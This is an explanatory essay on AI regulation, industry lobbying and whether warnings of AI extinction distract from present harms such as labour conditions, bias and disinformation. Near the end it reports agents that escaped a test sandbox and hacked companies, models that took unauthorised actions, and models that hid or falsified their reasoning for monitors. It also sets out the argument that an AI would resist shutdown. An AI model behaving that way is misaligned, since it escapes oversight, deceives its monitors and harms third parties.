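In 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill aimed at the kind of disaster AI executives had been warning about. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The bill did not address wages, electricity or copyright.

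OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set safety rules for the most powerful models and that the bill would drive companies out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

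This fits poorly with O'Keeffe's version. The $100 million threshold would have exempted almost every start-up, but the bill could still have held back a challenger about to join the leaders, and three of the leaders opposed it anyway. It also fits poorly with the idea that companies want legislators to concentrate on catastrophe, since they were happier with general warnings than with a law that acted on them. In 2025 California passed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it.

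Most of the money for the 2026 elections went to opponents of such laws. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes separate AI laws in each state, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on severe AI risks. Meta put $65 million into funds of its own, the New York Times reported in February 2026. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. These figures leave out later donations, but the imbalance is large. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) nonetheless judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well.

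### Requests for a slowdown, and voluntary promises

The companies' public position shifted again in September 2026. On the 12th, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Hermann (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI et Elon Musk veulent ralentir sur l’IA*, reports that OpenAI and Musk also called for a slowdown and that the White House refused.

Le Recul's *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026) points to another of Amodei's requests, an exemption from American competition law. He had a good reason to ask, because rivals who agree to hold back their products risk prosecution as a cartel. But a cartel would want the same exemption, so outsiders can't tell an honest agreement from a cartel without seeing the terms, such as who checks that the companies are slowing down and whether newcomers may carry on.

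On 29 September, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reports the first results in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow in January.

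A stronger version of the critics' argument is that vague dangers suit voluntary promises, because a company can say that nobody yet understands the problem well enough to write a law. It cannot say that about a minimum wage or a water meter, and the measures Reuters lists address neither.

But the government chose the voluntary form at least as much as the companies did. Noovo Info's *IA de pointe* (2026) reports that in October an Anthropic co-founder was still asking for stricter regulation, complaining that the toys he bought for his children faced more rules than the superintelligence he worked on. Such warnings have also hurt Anthropic by giving governments a reason to restrict its products. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw its two most advanced models, and access was restored only on 1 July. Boursorama's *Régulation de l'IA* (2026) describes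 the episode as a turn towards restraining America's own champions.

The critics' claim about lobbying holds only in a weaker form. Large AI companies often welcome regulation in general but resist binding rules that would cost them money, whether those rules address present harms or harms that may come in ten years. Anthropic is a partial exception, though its request for an exemption from competition law deserves suspicion until the terms are known. Fear of extinction plays a small part in this lobbying. The companies that asked the EU to delay its protections for job applicants cited competitiveness, and one of them was Mistral, whose chief executive regards the extreme risks as science fiction.

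## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

Even if fear of extinction has done little to shape the laws, it could still distract people from other subjects, and researchers can test directly whether it does.

### What readers worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report the best test so far in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select only the supportive results afterwards.

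One of four groups read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic danger. Another read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, participants also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

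The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe even after reading about catastrophe.

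One result fits Prévost's argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051). When the third experiment repeated the question with 4,800 people, the rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The earlier drop was probably chance too, and it was less than 5% of the scale. Still, the paper's title is firmer than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as mixed, with no consistent evidence of distraction.

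Participants also read only five headlines, which is little compared with years of news. The present harms that worried them most were familiar ones, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Reading about extinction cannot make people less worried about Nairobi's data labellers if they have never heard of them. If stories about extinction hide data work, they probably do so by displacing articles about it. The experiments could not detect that, because the researchers chose what everyone read.

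Talk of extinction may not attract much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns built on it have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. To make campaigns more effective, they recommend talking about the kind of harm that Prévost says talk of extinction hides.

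### Newsrooms, funders and governments

Individuals can worry about catastrophe and present harms at once more easily than a newspaper can give both top placement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this distinction, treating the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

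Critics have mostly worried that talk of catastrophe distracts institutions. An essay in Noema, an American magazine, warned that talk of extinction could distract regulators, researchers and the public from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. The journal Nature made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial, adding that such talk lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion.

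Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned these complaints into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves;
- it lets companies frame the public discussion around the future;
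- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, the philosophers ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Critics of Thibault Prévost's argument find little support for most of it. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of catastrophe. Whistleblowers say OpenAI made staff sign agreements that discouraged them from reporting safety risks to regulators, which would be odd if the company wanted those risks discussed. In California, Governor Newsom signed laws against deepfakes, a present harm, but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks.

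Swoboda and colleagues' answer on executives is less convincing. They say that executives have always dominated policy debates and usually play down the risks of their products, as tobacco companies did. But that makes AI executives an exception, which is what Prévost is trying to explain. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction could occur. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to stop a future system from escaping control, so money spent on one problem may not help with the other. One of the paper's seven contributors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

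Evidence on attention itself comes from Erich Grunewald, who in 2023 compared searches, grants and policies before and after that spring's warnings of AI catastrophe. Google searches for AI ethics, and for most of the people and groups who campaign on present harms, held steady or rose. Using a statistical model, he found no clear effect for most topics, though more interest in extinction went with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased software.

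Groups working on present harms also continued to receive money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. Grunewald's best evidence for the critics was the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with extinction or related subjects and one dealt with democracy and rights. The organisers replied that other forums already handled present harms.

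Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to those who worry about extinction, called each of these strands weak on its own. They also cover only a few months, and foundations are slow to change course. The main difficulty is that ChatGPT made every AI subject more popular in 2023, so interest in present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without the warnings.

More recent evidence suggests that extinction has not come to dominate specialists' priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for the years to 2030. If their choices had been spread evenly, 12.5% of the experts would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Two of those three are also on the critics' list.

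### The French debate of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 put extinction back in the headlines, which allowed a rough test of the argument in France. If talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms, French writers should have had less to say about those harms.

Many of them used the story to write about present harms. Frustration Magazine's *L'IA va-t-elle vraiment « tous nous tuer » ?*, published that month, lists lost jobs, surveillance and ecological damage before loss of control over AI, which its writer, Rob Grams, also accepts as a real risk. He thinks talk of humanity's end within a few years goes too far, and that such media storms have perverse effects. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) considers five extinction scenarios and suggests that the most credible danger may be AI's effect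 on society, through unemployment, disinformation and division. Fourquet and Cattan argue in *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?* (2026) that the true danger is to democracy.

In the interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, the French doctor and essayist Laurent Alexandre said that AI should surpass almost every human's intelligence in 2027. He complained that politicians were ignoring this, and he wanted to stop AI from improving itself without supervision. He went on to discuss universities and jobs in the same interview.

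These are opinion pieces and interviews, and nobody has counted how many reports on wages or electricity editors dropped that month to cover Coxon. But they show that a headline about extinction can give critics of the industry an audience. The LessWrong forum post *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this is the normal pattern, and that people who start worrying about one thing AI might do tend to worry more about the others.

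### Whether the warnings are sincere

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, rather than fake. In his account, researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He also said that private companies should not be making this decision alone, and he left the industry.

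Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, another research leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories had signed a letter asking for ways to slow the automated development of AI.

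In November the news site Axios found the same fears among unnamed staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models and that some wanted training to stop. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

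Some French commentators suspected a publicity operation. Atlantico's opinion piece *Operation IApocalypse* (2026) alleges that someone orchestrated the spread of Coxon's post. Even if that were true, it would not show that he didn't mean what he wrote. A company would also be unlikely to market itself by having its head of alignment announce that it has no plan.

In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential" risks to humanity, Imperatrice (2026) reports in *Avant son entrée en Bourse, Anthropic alerte*. This warning is harder to interpret because American companies selling shares have to disclose serious risks, and doing so protects them if shareholders later sue. Lawyers would probably have wanted a warning like this whether the founders were terrified or merely careful.

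The staff, then, are probably sincere, which weakens Prévost's suggestion that people who predict catastrophe are selling something. It does much less to weaken his complaint that the panic pleases the industry, because Coxon's sincere warning could still have impressed investors. When he resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for Prospect, the British science writer Philip Ball argues that the technology giants cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and did it so well that they now seem to believe it themselves. If he is right, a warning from these companies can be both honest and self-serving.

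Sincerity affects how a critic should respond. Exposing a liar's motive is often enough to defeat the lie, but if Hubinger means what he says, a critic has to show that he is wrong.

### Whether the catastrophe could happen

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. When the BBC's Newsnight asked him about Hubinger's figure in September 2026, he called it "not unreasonable". Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors wrote less bleakly in 2024: "There is a responsible path—if we have the wisdom to take it."

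Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to disaster in the work of Bengio and others, one of which is misuse. In 2022, researchers showed that an AI built to design medicines could just as easily propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. Similar tools might help a small group make a deadly germ.

The other route is loss of control, and the argument for it has several steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, like King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to become gold and then could not eat. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gains resources and protects the goal from change, so a capable AI would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off or correct it. If AI also becomes good at improving AI, it could become better at planning than the people trying to stop it. The argument does not require the machine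 to hate anyone or be conscious.

Lux's summary of Prévost's book rejects the argument for AI catastrophe without saying which step fails. Ball writes that the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities. He objects that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and that the industry imposed the story. His own examples make the claim about the industry doubtful, since he notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was building chatbots, gave such warnings years ago.

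Other sceptics do attack particular steps in the argument for catastrophe. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a superintelligent system would disregard human values such as the wrongness of killing. Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have good reason to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, once said that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried, mainly about misuse.

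The events of 2026 weaken the switch-off argument in particular. In July, OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a closed test, reached the internet and broke into several companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. This could make it harder to notice a danger in time to switch a system off.

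These incidents show that an AI system can do serious harm that nobody asked for. They are weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. The companies were testing the models' hacking skills at the time, so the models were doing what they had been set to do, but on systems they had no permission to hack. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were trying to survive or gain power. People were also still in charge, since OpenAI and Anthropic were able to pause training while they investigated.

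AI's progress in mathematics needs the same care. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unproven for more than 150 years. We can no longer safely assume that machines will reason less well than the best humans. But proving a theorem is different from running power stations or deceiving a government. Mathematicians can also check a proof line by line, while nobody has an equivalent way to check a model's aims.

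Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are informed guesses, which nobody can calibrate against past extinctions. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked about losing control of AI. But the larger the possible harm, the less likely it has to be to deserve study, which is the idea behind the title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial.

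### Causes and remedies in common

Some researchers reject the choice between addressing present harms and preventing future catastrophes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms AI already does can make other catastrophes more likely or worse. For example, a country divided by AI-generated falsehoods would cope badly with a pandemic.

The two kinds of risk also share causes. According to Marks, commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep companies building systems they cannot reliably control. The same pressure gives them a reason to pay contractors as little as possible and to build data centres faster than local grids can handle. In both cases a few companies make the decisions, and outsiders have little power to inspect or stop them.

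Weak oversight matters both to people worried about present harms and to people worried about catastrophe. An article in TIME recommends independent audits of AI laboratories, because auditors have already uncovered bias in facial recognition and could also catch a system escaping human control. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say they also take long-term risks seriously, but want the debate to concentrate on who is responsible for AI now.

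Measures against present harms overlap only partly with measures against catastrophe. Higher wages for data labellers would not help keep an AI inside a closed test. An auditor who checks a model for deception will not learn what the developer's contractors pay their workers, unless legislators make that part of the audit.
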